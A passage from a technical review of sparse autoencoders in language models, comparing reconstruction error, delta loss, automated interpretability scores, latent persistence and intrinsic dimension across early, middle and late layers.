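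A fixed L0 also favours some depths over others. Before the first block of GPT-2, two active entries are enough to reconstruct the activation perfectly, so an L0 of 64 is more than enough. A deeper layer may represent many more things about each token, in which case 64 may be too few, as the LLaDA results suggest. A comparison at one L0 therefore partly measures how well that L0 suits each layer. A better comparison would measure how many active latents each layer needs to reach a given error, but this requires several SAEs per layer.

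The effect of L0 also depends on the metric. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance, averaged over all layers, but improved delta loss. But at layer 6 of FlatASCEND, Sainsbury and colleagues found that L0 was the main influence on explained variance, and that widening the dictionary beyond four times the activation width made little difference.

Finally, the choice of text affects reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B was close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and rose until it levelled off, so error will be lower in studies that use short texts. Their SAEs also did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. These effects matter little when comparing layers within one study, but they make it unwise to compare layers across studies.

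### A 1% error that loses everything

Even with all of this under control, a small error can remove exactly the information that later layers need. Suppose that a layer's activations vary along only two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ and $v$:

$$x = a\,u + b\,v$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are independent and average zero. The first has a variance of 99 and represents the current token. The second is +1 if the subject of the sentence is singular and −1 if it is plural, so its variance is 1. An SAE that has room for only one of the directions will reduce its error most by keeping $u$. Its reconstruction is then $\hat{x} = a\,u$, and

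$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\mathbb{E}[b^2]} = \frac{1}{99+1} = 1\%$$

An explained variance of 99% would be higher than that of most SAEs in this section. But suppose the later layers use only $v$, to choose between "is" and "are". With the real activation, the model gives the correct verb a probability of 95%, so the loss is 0.05. With the reconstruction, which lacks $v$, the model gives each verb a probability of 50%, so the loss is 0.69 and the delta loss is 0.64. An SAE that kept $v$ and dropped $u$ would explain only 1% of the variance but have a delta loss of zero.

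Delta loss shows the problem here because we measured it at the verb. Researchers normally average it over all tokens in ordinary text. If only one token in 50 depends on $v$, the average is about 0.013, which is lower than the delta loss at the best layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A direction that matters on very few tokens, as a deception direction might, could disappear from the reconstruction without noticeably affecting either score.

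This may be a bigger problem in the middle layers than in the early ones. In the first layers, the current token's identity accounts for much of the variance and is also what the next layers use, but by the middle of the model the predictions depend on much else. For example, the content that the J-lens reads from the middle layers accounts for only a small share of their variance. An FVU of 10% could therefore represent a very different loss of useful information at layer 1 than at layer 15.

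A real model shows the same pattern in an extreme form. Zeng and colleagues' main method, ScopeSAE, trains one SAE on activations from layers 3 to 11. For each token, it uses the layer whose activation matters most for the next-token prediction, judged by the gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the probability of the correct token. The researchers then split the SAE's error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it.

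The average absolute cosine between the error and the gradient was 0.0103, which corresponds to about 0.01% of the error's squared length lying along the gradient. Adding this part of the error back to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss by 0.111, while adding back the rest raised it by 0.330.

The model did better without most of what ScopeSAE failed to reconstruct. Overall, ScopeSAE's reconstruction gave a delta loss of −0.20, meaning that the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with the real activation. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 had a delta loss of about 0.10, even though its normalised reconstruction error was lower, at 0.13 compared with 0.24 for ScopeSAE.

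The result was almost the same when the researchers chose the layer using the model's own top guess instead of the correct next token, so the improvement does not seem to depend on having that token. The improvement came entirely from tokens on which the model's guess was right, where delta loss was −0.44; on the others it was +0.14. The reconstruction seems to make the model more confident in what it already predicts, which lowers the loss on average.

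Other studies have also found negative delta losses. Wang and colleagues found that inserting SAEs with few active latents into early layers of diffusion models reduced the loss. The effect was weak or absent in comparable ordinary models. Lieberum and colleagues sometimes saw a reduction when they tested SAEs on user prompts to an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Their explanation is that the last stages of training teach a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type. A delta loss near zero therefore does not prove that a reconstruction is accurate, since harmful and helpful errors can cancel out.

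Sainsbury and colleagues used the clinical model's layer 6 latents to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, based on their first 48 hours. This test doesn't depend on next-token loss. The latents scored an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original activations. Despite an explained variance of 0.895, the latents also did worse than a simple count of the codes in each patient's record, which scored 0.864.

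The gap was wider for predicting length of hospital stay in the outpatient data, where $R^2$ was 0.673 with the original activations and 0.133 with the latents. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest latents preserves distinct events but loses the many weak activations that encode quantities. If so, keeping more latents should have helped, but $R^2$ fell to −0.152 when they raised L0 from 16 to 128. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, so the predictor was probably overfitting, and some of the gap may come from the predictor instead of the SAE.

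### Linear and nonlinear error

Researchers can also ask what kind of information is in the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and tried to predict each error from the original activation with a linear regression. This splits the error in two:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

The linear error is $Bx$, where $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from $x$ (leaving out a constant term). The nonlinear error $r$ is the rest.

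The two-direction example shows why the split might be useful. The SAE there has no latent for $v$, so its error is always $b\,v$, the part of $x$ along $v$, which a fixed matrix can extract. Features that an SAE hasn't learned yet should therefore appear mostly as linear error, which a larger dictionary should reduce. Now suppose an SAE has a latent for $v$ but sets it to zero whenever $b$ is below 0.5. The error is then $0.4\,v$ when $b = 0.4$ and zero when $b = 3$. No fixed matrix can produce both results, so part of this error is nonlinear, and adding latents may not reduce it.

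Engels and colleagues found that between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error was linear, depending on the SAE. Wider SAEs had less linear error. The nonlinear error, measured as a share of the activation's variance, stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. The researchers saw this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both about halfway through. If the trend continues, no dictionary can reduce the error below a certain level at a given L0. This would fit an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues, whose formula for how error falls with dictionary size worked best with a constant term.

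Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each of the two parts of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well than the one for the linear part and had less interpretable latents, which supports the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features. Each part still raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

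There is little evidence on how this split changes with depth. Engels and colleagues did measure across layers how well a linear probe can predict the *size* of the error from the activation, which is a related quantity. They used SAEs with an L0 of about 50 for both Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection that covers every layer. The probe's $R^2$ was low in the first few layers, then rose quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95. It stayed there through most of the network, with a slight dip towards the end, and dropped steeply in the last few layers.

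So in the middle layers, some direction in the activation indicates how badly the SAE will do on a token, and this signal is weaker in the first layers. The curve doesn't show how much of the error is nonlinear at each depth. The researchers applied the same test to the linear and nonlinear parts separately for 329 SAEs, but pooled all layers into one distribution.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A slower, more careful method of choosing the active latents helped only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model helped more, which suggests that some of what looks like unstructured error at one layer reflects structure that an SAE can find in earlier layers. This would be hard to discover from SAEs that are each trained on a single layer. The case for scaling up also has an important gap, because the apparent floor was measured at layers halfway through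 two models. If the floor is much lower near the input, widening the dictionaries could keep improving early-layer reconstructions well past the width at which it stops helping in the middle.

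## Are features in deeper layers harder to explain?

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error even if no one can tell what its latents respond to. Researchers mainly use automated interpretability scores to test whether latents can be explained, and in several models these scores are lowest around the middle layers. But the scores tend to be highest for latents that hardly need explaining, so it is unclear how much the dip reveals about those layers.

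### How a latent gets its score

An automated interpretability score measures how well a judge, usually a second language model, can use a latent's description to predict where the latent is active in new passages. These scores are often based on small samples. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, scores 128 latents from each SAE. It collects activations on 2 million tokens, then uses 15 samples per latent to write the description and 15 others to test the judge.

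In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trace the procedure to Steven Bills and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to describe single neurons. Bills and colleagues scored the descriptions by simulation, which takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tasks that take less, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the judge decides only whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent is active on those tokens.

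In some newer tests, a language model instead writes text to fit the description. In *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the latent is more active, on average, on the first five. The *input score* is the percentage of descriptions that pass. *Generative accuracy*, a stricter measure, is the share of ten new sentences that raise the latent's activation above half its recorded maximum.

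Their *output score* tests whether the description fits the latent's effect on the model's output. The researchers amplify the latent while the model continues short prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random latents. A judge picks which of the three sets of continuations best fits the description, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

### A dip halfway through

SAEExplainer is a language model that learns to turn a latent's direction into a description without seeing any text that activates the latent. He, Zhao and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 9B at layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37, which they place at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% depth. All three scores peaked at layer 12 and dipped at layer 20. After that, the input score recovered and stayed above 80%, while the output score kept falling to its minimum at layer 37.

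Descriptions that other models wrote from activating passages also did worse in the middle layers, which suggests that the dip isn't only due to this unusual explainer having trouble with directions from those layers. The table gives input scores (in %) for 300 latents per layer, grouped by the model that wrote the descriptions.

| Model | Layer and relative depth | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
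|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 (50%) | 62.7 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 (76%) | 70.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 (50%) | 49.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 (81%) | 56.0 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10 (24%) | 67.3 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 (50%) | 38.3 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 51.0 |

In all three models, the halfway layer has the lower score whichever model wrote the descriptions. Each score has a sampling error of about 4 to 6 points, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all twelve gaps are in the same direction. Older simulation scores for Gemma 2 9B fit this pattern. Gemini Flash described latents from layers 9, 20 and 31, and predicted their activations least accurately at layer 20.

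However, generative accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B went the other way and was higher at layer 15 than at layer 25 for every source of descriptions. The recovery after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B may also depend on how much training the explainer gets. In a separate test of random variation, explainers trained on 10,000 latents from layer 29 averaged an input score of 77.5%, about the same as the 77.3% at layer 20, where the explainer had trained on 15,000.

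The drop in Gemma 2 27B is suspiciously large. At layer 22, the output scores in the same comparison were between 33% and 40%, so the judge did little better than guessing. He, Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models may have features of different granularity. The SAE itself may also be poor, or amplifying its latents at the chosen strengths may not work well.

### Better descriptions narrow the gap

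A low score may reflect a bad description of an explainable latent. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI agent that revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds. For each latent, the agent describes what activates it, what it causes, and how the two are connected. For example, a latent might fire on "cat" and "kitten" but make words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

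The input description gets two scores. *Coverage* is the share of matching prompts that activate the latent, and *boundary rejection* is the share of closely related but non-matching prompts that don't activate it. The output score rises when a description covers tokens the latent promotes and falls when it covers tokens the latent suppresses. A judge rates the connection from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for 50 latents at each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B, before and after revision.

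| Layer (of 26) | Coverage | Boundary rejection | Output score | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.23 → 0.68 | 2.9 → 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 2.7 → 3.9 |
| 12 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.28 → 0.66 | 2.9 → 3.9 |
| 18 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 2.6 → 3.9 |
| 24 | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.74 → 0.94 | 0.47 → 0.70 | 3.7 → 4.3 |

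The first drafts fit the view that early layers are easy to explain. Layer 0 has the best input descriptions by a clear margin, and boundary rejection is much lower in the deeper layers because the drafts there were too broad. Revision removes most of this difference. Much of the apparent difficulty of deeper layers was therefore in writing the first description. However, the agent revises until it passes these same tests, so it may partly have learned to satisfy them.

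Layer 0 also has the *worst* first drafts of output descriptions, while layer 24 has the best. SAEExplainer's output score was lowest near the end of the model, but the two results may be compatible because He, Zhao and colleagues use one description for both inputs and outputs, while Liu and colleagues write one for each. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had inputs and outputs that differed in meaning. If a late latent fires on cats and promotes "cute", the description "cats" would do well on the input test and probably badly on the output test. SAEExplainer's output score may therefore fall because one description isn't enough for a late latent, even if its inputs and outputs are each easy to describe.

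Middle layers may be harder to explain because neither a latent's inputs nor its outputs make its meaning clear. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which studies models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, gives its explainer the passages that activate each latent and the tokens it promotes. The passages are usually sufficient for early latents, and the promoted tokens are more informative for late ones. For abstract latents in the middle layers, typically neither is conclusive. The pipeline also gives the explainer each latent's layer and the kinds of latents to expect there. This may improve the descriptions, but using them as evidence that middle layers are more abstract would be circular.

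### A perfect score for a search term

All of these scores measure how well a description predicts a latent's behaviour, not how much we learn from it. Suppose latent A fires only on the word "papers", and its description is "the word *papers*". The judge gets ten test passages, five of which activate the latent. It can classify all ten correctly just by looking for the word, so the score is 1.0, but we have learned only that the model can tell one word from another.

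Latent B fires when a writer concedes a point before disagreeing with it. The judge recognises four of the five concessions and wrongly accepts one of the other passages, so the score is 0.8. Latent B gets the lower score even though it reveals far more about what the model has inferred from the text.

A deeper layer can have a lower average score even if neither kind of latent has become harder to explain. If 60% of one layer's latents are like A and 40% are like B, the layer's average score is 0.92. If a deeper layer has 20% like A and 80% like B, its average is 0.84. Single-word latents are most common at the very start of GPT-2 small, so a falling average could partly reflect a change in the mix of latents.

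### Latents from random transformers

If the scores detected concepts that a model had learned, they should be poor for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of copies with random weights. In the first kind, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the other weights. In the third, they used the models' actual weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

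In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively poorly. An earlier test by Bricken and colleagues also distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, so the failure to separate them isn't universal.

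Scores fell with depth in both the trained and the random versions of the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but there was no overall decline in the model with 1 billion. The layers of a random transformer do not build increasingly abstract concepts, so a decline with depth is not enough to show that a trained model's layers do.

Undertraining the SAE can also cause a decline. For Pythia-1B, the researchers compared SAEs trained on 1 million tokens with SAEs trained on 1 billion. The undertrained ones scored only slightly lower in the earliest layers, but their scores dropped sharply with depth. Someone with only the undertrained SAEs might wrongly conclude that features in deeper layers are harder to explain.

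Random transformers can produce such latents because they still receive text. The word "papers" has the same embedding wherever it appears, and even random layers leave a recognisable trace of it. The simplest case is a single matrix multiplication. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

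$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code $z$ is the same, so researchers can still use an SAE to look for it. In small experiments, the outputs of random MLPs were also fairly easy to represent sparsely, even though MLPs are nonlinear. Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism explains the results in full transformers.

They also tried a simple measure that does separate the two kinds of model. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy

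$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is zero for a latent that fires only on "papers", and 3 bits for one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth. In the random versions, it did not show this growth, and it was generally lower.

Individual latents of Pythia-6.9B also differ between the random and trained versions. In the random versions, latents whose activations were spread over many tokens (high entropy) tended to have poor scores. The trained version had some high-entropy latents with high scores, meaning that one description covered many different words. These latents best support the claim that SAEs find learned concepts, but averaging over all latents hides them.

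Some of the descriptions were wrong even for trivial latents. One latent from layer 20 of a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explaining model described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An automated label can make a latent sound abstract when it only responds to a string of letters.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a latent is useful either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on the middle layers of three models and used their latents to steer what the models wrote. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better at steering about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This weak association disappeared when the researchers selected the latents that changed the model's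 predictions most.

### Would the same latent get the same score twice?

To put a number on the noise in automated scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. They computed it for one layer of each of two models:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a latent}}}$$

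When only the random draw of passages changed, detection on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.18, so about four fifths of the variation was noise. Simulation's ICC was around zero. Detection was more reliable when the explaining model changed, with an ICC of 0.75. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the researchers only reworded the description (0.24), whereas simulation and detection were both above 0.8.

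Heap and colleagues mainly used the fuzzing score, so some of the overlap between their trained and random models could be due to fuzzing being a poor measure. But they found similar overlaps with detection, and both scores clearly separated the control from the rest.

Averaging over a layer cancels much of this noise, but not all of it. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections, a spread as large as many differences between layers. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether changing the text shifts every layer's score by the same amount. If changing the text affects deeper layers more, it could change how scores vary with depth.

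*C²R* reports more favourable results for the judge, GPT-5-mini. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74, and its scores correlated with those of the larger GPT-5 at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE. This is good evidence that the judge applies descriptions sensibly, but the judge can't correct for an unrepresentative set of passages.

### Second meanings that the tests miss

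A latent can get a perfect score and still be polysemantic. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose these mentions make up 0.01% of all tokens and the description covers only Socrates. A test on 100 random tokens then has about a 99% chance of including neither. In that case, the judge correctly predicts "inactive" every time, and the test doesn't reveal that the description is incomplete.

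Zhang and Wang propose a harder test. The judge has to order three examples, one each from the latent's low, medium and high activations. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. They applied the test to more than 600 SAEs and compared latents by their *dominance*, the average share of the total activation that a latent contributes. Judges ordered the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest.

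The difference is small and did not appear for JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope. But it suggests that an unweighted average over latents may slightly overstate how well we understand an activation, since the latents that contribute most to the activation are a little harder to explain.

Tests based on generated text have a different weakness, which is that they can miss unrelated inputs that also activate a latent. If the description is "Socrates", a language model will write sentences about Socrates, and the latent will fire. The model may then write about Plato to test the boundary, and the latent won't fire. But the model won't write about Los Angeles, so the test can't show whether the latent fires on that too. The input scores in *SAEExplainer* and *From Input to Output* both have this weakness because they only check whether the described inputs activate the latent. Their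 results by depth therefore show how easily we can find one correct trigger for a latent, and a layer full of polysemantic latents could still score very well.

### Adding an adjective

Labels may also be less stable than they look. If a latent means "tool", it should be active on "shovel" in both "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They recorded the set $S_0$ of latents active on the noun alone and the set $S_k$ active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives, and computed the share that disappeared:

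$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

If 50 latents are active on "shovel" and 35 of them remain active on "yellow shovel", the loss is 30%. Typical losses were between 20% and 60%. They grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth.

Some loss is unsurprising. In the first layers, the activation at "shovel" is still close to the word's embedding, so an adjective can't change it much. By later layers, the model has had more chances to combine the two words, and it might reasonably represent a yellow shovel as something other than a shovel plus yellowness. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents also have to drop one latent for every new one that activates.

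Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to prevent a specific latent, say for yellow objects, from taking over from a general one. Such takeovers are therefore probably not the main cause of the losses. They also used each layer's SAE to look for the lost latents in the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% had been active earlier in the computation. At the noun, most of these latents were near the threshold for being active and few were strongly negative. The model may therefore have already used the information, or still have it in a weaker form.

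The lost latents also had slightly lower automated interpretability scores than those that stayed. This is weak evidence of a problem with labels. A latent labelled "tools" that turns off after "yellow" has an exception missing from its label, and a test on randomly chosen passages is unlikely to find it. If such exceptions become more common with depth, labels in deeper layers would be less reliable than their scores indicate.

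### Difficult or polysemantic?

The halfway dip could occur because latents respond to several unrelated things, or because they respond to one abstract thing that is hard to put into words. Entropy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a latent that fires on "sorry", "apologies" and "my fault" is spread over several tokens but is still monosemantic.

Asking people directly comes closer to measuring monosemanticity. Five human raters judged 405 latents from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They saw examples from the full range of each latent's activations, not just the strongest, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the latent was mostly monosemantic. Their ratings were about equally high for latents from three types of SAE.

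The raters' results compare types of SAE, not layers, and the sample would be too small to compare layers precisely. Only 45 of the latents at each layer came from the residual stream. If about two thirds of them were monosemantic, two layers would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before we could rule out chance, so a moderate fall in monosemanticity between the first quarter and the middle of the model could easily go unnoticed.

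## What changes in the representation between early and middle layers?

Explainability scores dip halfway through several models, and reconstruction error rises in some of them. Both changes could come from the model or from the SAEs used to study it. If middle layers hold information in a form that is hard to take apart, every method will run into the problem, but if the problem comes from how SAEs work, a better design could remove it. Researchers have measured several differences between early and middle layers that might explain these changes.

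### Information that lasts across many tokens

A middle-layer activation may represent things that stay true for a whole passage, such as its topic. Cagnetta and Acevedo measure how long information lasts without having to know what it is. They shift and rescale each layer's activations so that the average is zero and the average squared length is 1. The autocorrelation of layer $\ell$ is then the average dot product between the activation $\phi$ at a reference position $T$ and the activation $\tau$ tokens earlier:

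$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\right]$$

Suppose a layer represents the topic along one direction, and the component along that direction makes up 20% of the average squared length. If the topic is the same at both positions, this component adds 0.2 to the autocorrelation. A feature for the current token adds to it only when the same token, or a similar one, appears at both positions. An autocorrelation that falls slowly as $\tau$ grows therefore suggests that the layer holds long-lasting information.

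Cagnetta and Acevedo first tested this on synthetic text whose structure they controlled. Each sentence starts as one symbol, which is replaced by a pair, and each symbol in that pair is replaced by another pair, and so on for five rounds, giving 32 tokens. There are 32 possible symbols, and each can turn into eight different pairs. A hidden symbol therefore generates each pair and each group of four, eight or sixteen tokens. They trained a transformer with five blocks until its loss was almost as low as possible, then fitted each activation as a sum of separate vectors, one for each token and each hidden symbol. The residual is the share of the variance that no such sum can capture.

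| Layer | What the layer newly represents | Share of the variance where the group ends | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs | 89–99% | At most about 2% |
| 2 | Groups of four | 70–99% | Up to about 20% |
| 3 | Groups of eight | 83–90% | Up to 46% |
| 4 | Groups of sixteen | 7.5% | 30–50% at most positions |
| 5 | Mostly predictions of what comes next | – | Up to 67% |

In the first two layers, each block resolves almost exactly one level of the hierarchy. This correspondence is less exact at layers 3 and 4. Layer 3 has partial information about groups of sixteen before they are complete, and layer 4 represents the completed group only weakly.

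Symbols for larger groups also last longer. In layer 3, the symbol for the third group of eight accounts for 90% of the variance at position 24, where the group ends. It still accounts for 79% one token later, then fades to 2.6% by position 31. The autocorrelation drops sharply at the lags where these spans end, for instance by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8 in layer 4.

The residuals matter for SAEs, which also rebuild an activation as a sum of separate vectors. Such a sum is nearly perfect in layer 1 but misses a third or more of the variance at most positions in layer 4, even though the researchers knew every hidden variable and didn't limit how many they used. Residuals were largest where symbols from several levels occurred together. An SAE might do better by learning latents for combinations of symbols, but two symbols have 1,024 combinations and three have 32,768, so it would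 face the same growth that makes a lookup table impractical. If real middle layers are like this, part of the difficulty of interpreting them comes from the model itself. But the evidence comes from one artificial grammar and one training run, and nobody has shown that real text produces residuals of this size.

### How long do latents stay on in real models?

The hidden variables behind real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE latents as stand-ins. They measured each latent's persistence, which is the average number of consecutive tokens it stays active each time it fires, for the 1,000 most active latents per layer in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Persistence increased with depth in all five models, mostly over the first half, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter. Across layers, it correlated with the autocorrelation summed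 over all lags, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.93.

The increase is small in absolute terms. In Gemma 2 2B, average persistence rose from 1.1 tokens at layer 0 to 1.8. Even when the researchers ignored single-token gaps, fewer than 1% of the latents in any layer persisted for more than 25 tokens on average.

Latents that are active more often also have longer runs by chance. For example, a latent active on a random half of all tokens would have runs of two tokens on average. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the token positions within each text, which keeps each latent's frequency but destroys the order. After shuffling, average persistence in Gemma 2 2B stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at every depth, so frequency does not explain most of the growth in persistence across layers.

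Shuffling also showed that the autocorrelation has two parts. In deep layers the curve flattens out above zero, and this flat part remains after shuffling, so it comes from information shared across the whole text. When the researchers subtracted each text's average activation, the flat part disappeared. The remaining autocorrelation grew over the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off. Its correlation with average persistence was higher than before the subtraction in eight of the ten combinations of model and text collection. Both exceptions were for Gemma 2 9B.

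Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed latents from the activations during long firing episodes. Removing one persistent latent lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, and removing all active latents lowered it by 44% to 68%. Removing a latent that was active at the start of the episode but did not persist changed the autocorrelation by less than 1%. These results are weaker support than they appear, because removing a component that two vectors share will nearly always lower their dot product. Persistent latents also tended to make up more of the activation (a median of 1.2% of its squared length in Gemma 2 9B, against 0.29% for the others). The researchers ran this test only on the deepest layer with an available SAE, so it doesn't show how persistence changes with depth.

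Some information may also stay in the residual stream after the SAE latent that represents it stops firing. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tests this in middle or later layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. When a latent fires, the projection of the activations onto its direction rises, and the paper measures how much of that rise remains at later tokens. For example, if the projection is 2 on average, 10 when the latent fires and 4 five tokens later, a quarter of the rise remains. The rise faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. Earlier latent activations also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only when they came from the same document.

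### A hundred tokens, one example

Persistence could make latents harder to learn because neighbouring tokens repeat the same information. Suppose an SAE trains on a billion tokens and two features are each active on 10,000 of them. The first is active for one token at a time, so it occurs 10,000 separate times, while the second stays active for 100 tokens at a time, so it occurs in only 100 passages. If the second feature is "insurance fraud" and 60 of those passages are court filings, the SAE may learn a latent that mixes fraud with legal prose.

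A hundredth is the worst case, because such long runs are rare and the 100 tokens in a run differ in other ways, which helps the SAE separate the lasting feature from the features of individual words. At the average persistence in Gemma 2 2B, 100 active tokens would give about 91 episodes at layer 0 and about 56 in the deeper layers, roughly 40% fewer.

More training data would not remove the persistence, which is a property of the text and the model, but it would make up for the missing examples. The shortage of examples might partly explain why Heap and colleagues' undertrained SAEs lost much more explainability in deeper layers than in early ones. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by training SAEs on equal numbers of episodes instead of tokens.

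### More dimensions in the middle

Middle-layer activations may also vary in more ways at once. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it twists through 4,096-dimensional space.

Researchers can estimate the dimension of a layer's activations from the distances between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so doubling the number of neighbours requires increasing the distance by a factor of $2^{1/d}$. This factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.014 in 50 dimensions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied an estimator based on ratios of these distances to five models with 32 layers each, using the activation at the last token of 20-token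 passages.

The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, compared with 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream. In four of the models it was high from about layer 6 or 7 until about layer 20, and in OPT-6.7B from about layer 17 to 23. For shuffled text it stayed low at every layer, even though shuffled text contains at least as many distinct combinations of tokens. Early in training, it was also lower and varied less across layers. The peak therefore seems to reflect something the model has learned to do with meaningful text.

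From around the start of the peak, probes became less able to recover the passage's length or which words it contained. Probes for whether two words had been swapped, or whether one word made no sense in its sentence, were at or near their best accuracy during the peak. The peak also tended to start earlier in models that predicted text better. The rank correlation between its starting layer and the models' prediction error was 0.65, based on 15 combinations of model and text but only five models.

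*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that intrinsic dimension also grows over the course of a text as context accumulates. An SAE that uses the same number of latents for every token would then have too few later in the text. This could help explain why the error in Gemma 2 9B rises over the first few tokens.

The extra dimensions are in the model, while the fixed number of active latents is a choice made in designing the SAE. But intrinsic dimension is a poor guide to how many latents an SAE needs. If a model represented each of a thousand topics as a separate point, the set of points would have a dimension of zero but need many latents. Dimension also doesn't fit well with which layers are reconstructed worst. If it were the main obstacle, reconstruction should get worse about a fifth of the way through a model and recover after about 60%, but it was worst at the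 last layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and at layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B.

### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE represents each feature as one direction with a strength that is never negative, but some features need several dimensions. The day of the week, for example, can be a feature whose values lie on a circle. If only one latent is active at a time, changing its strength moves the reconstruction along a straight line, so the SAE can follow the circle only by switching latents. If two are active, the SAE can combine their directions to cover the arc between them, and has to switch only at the end of the arc.

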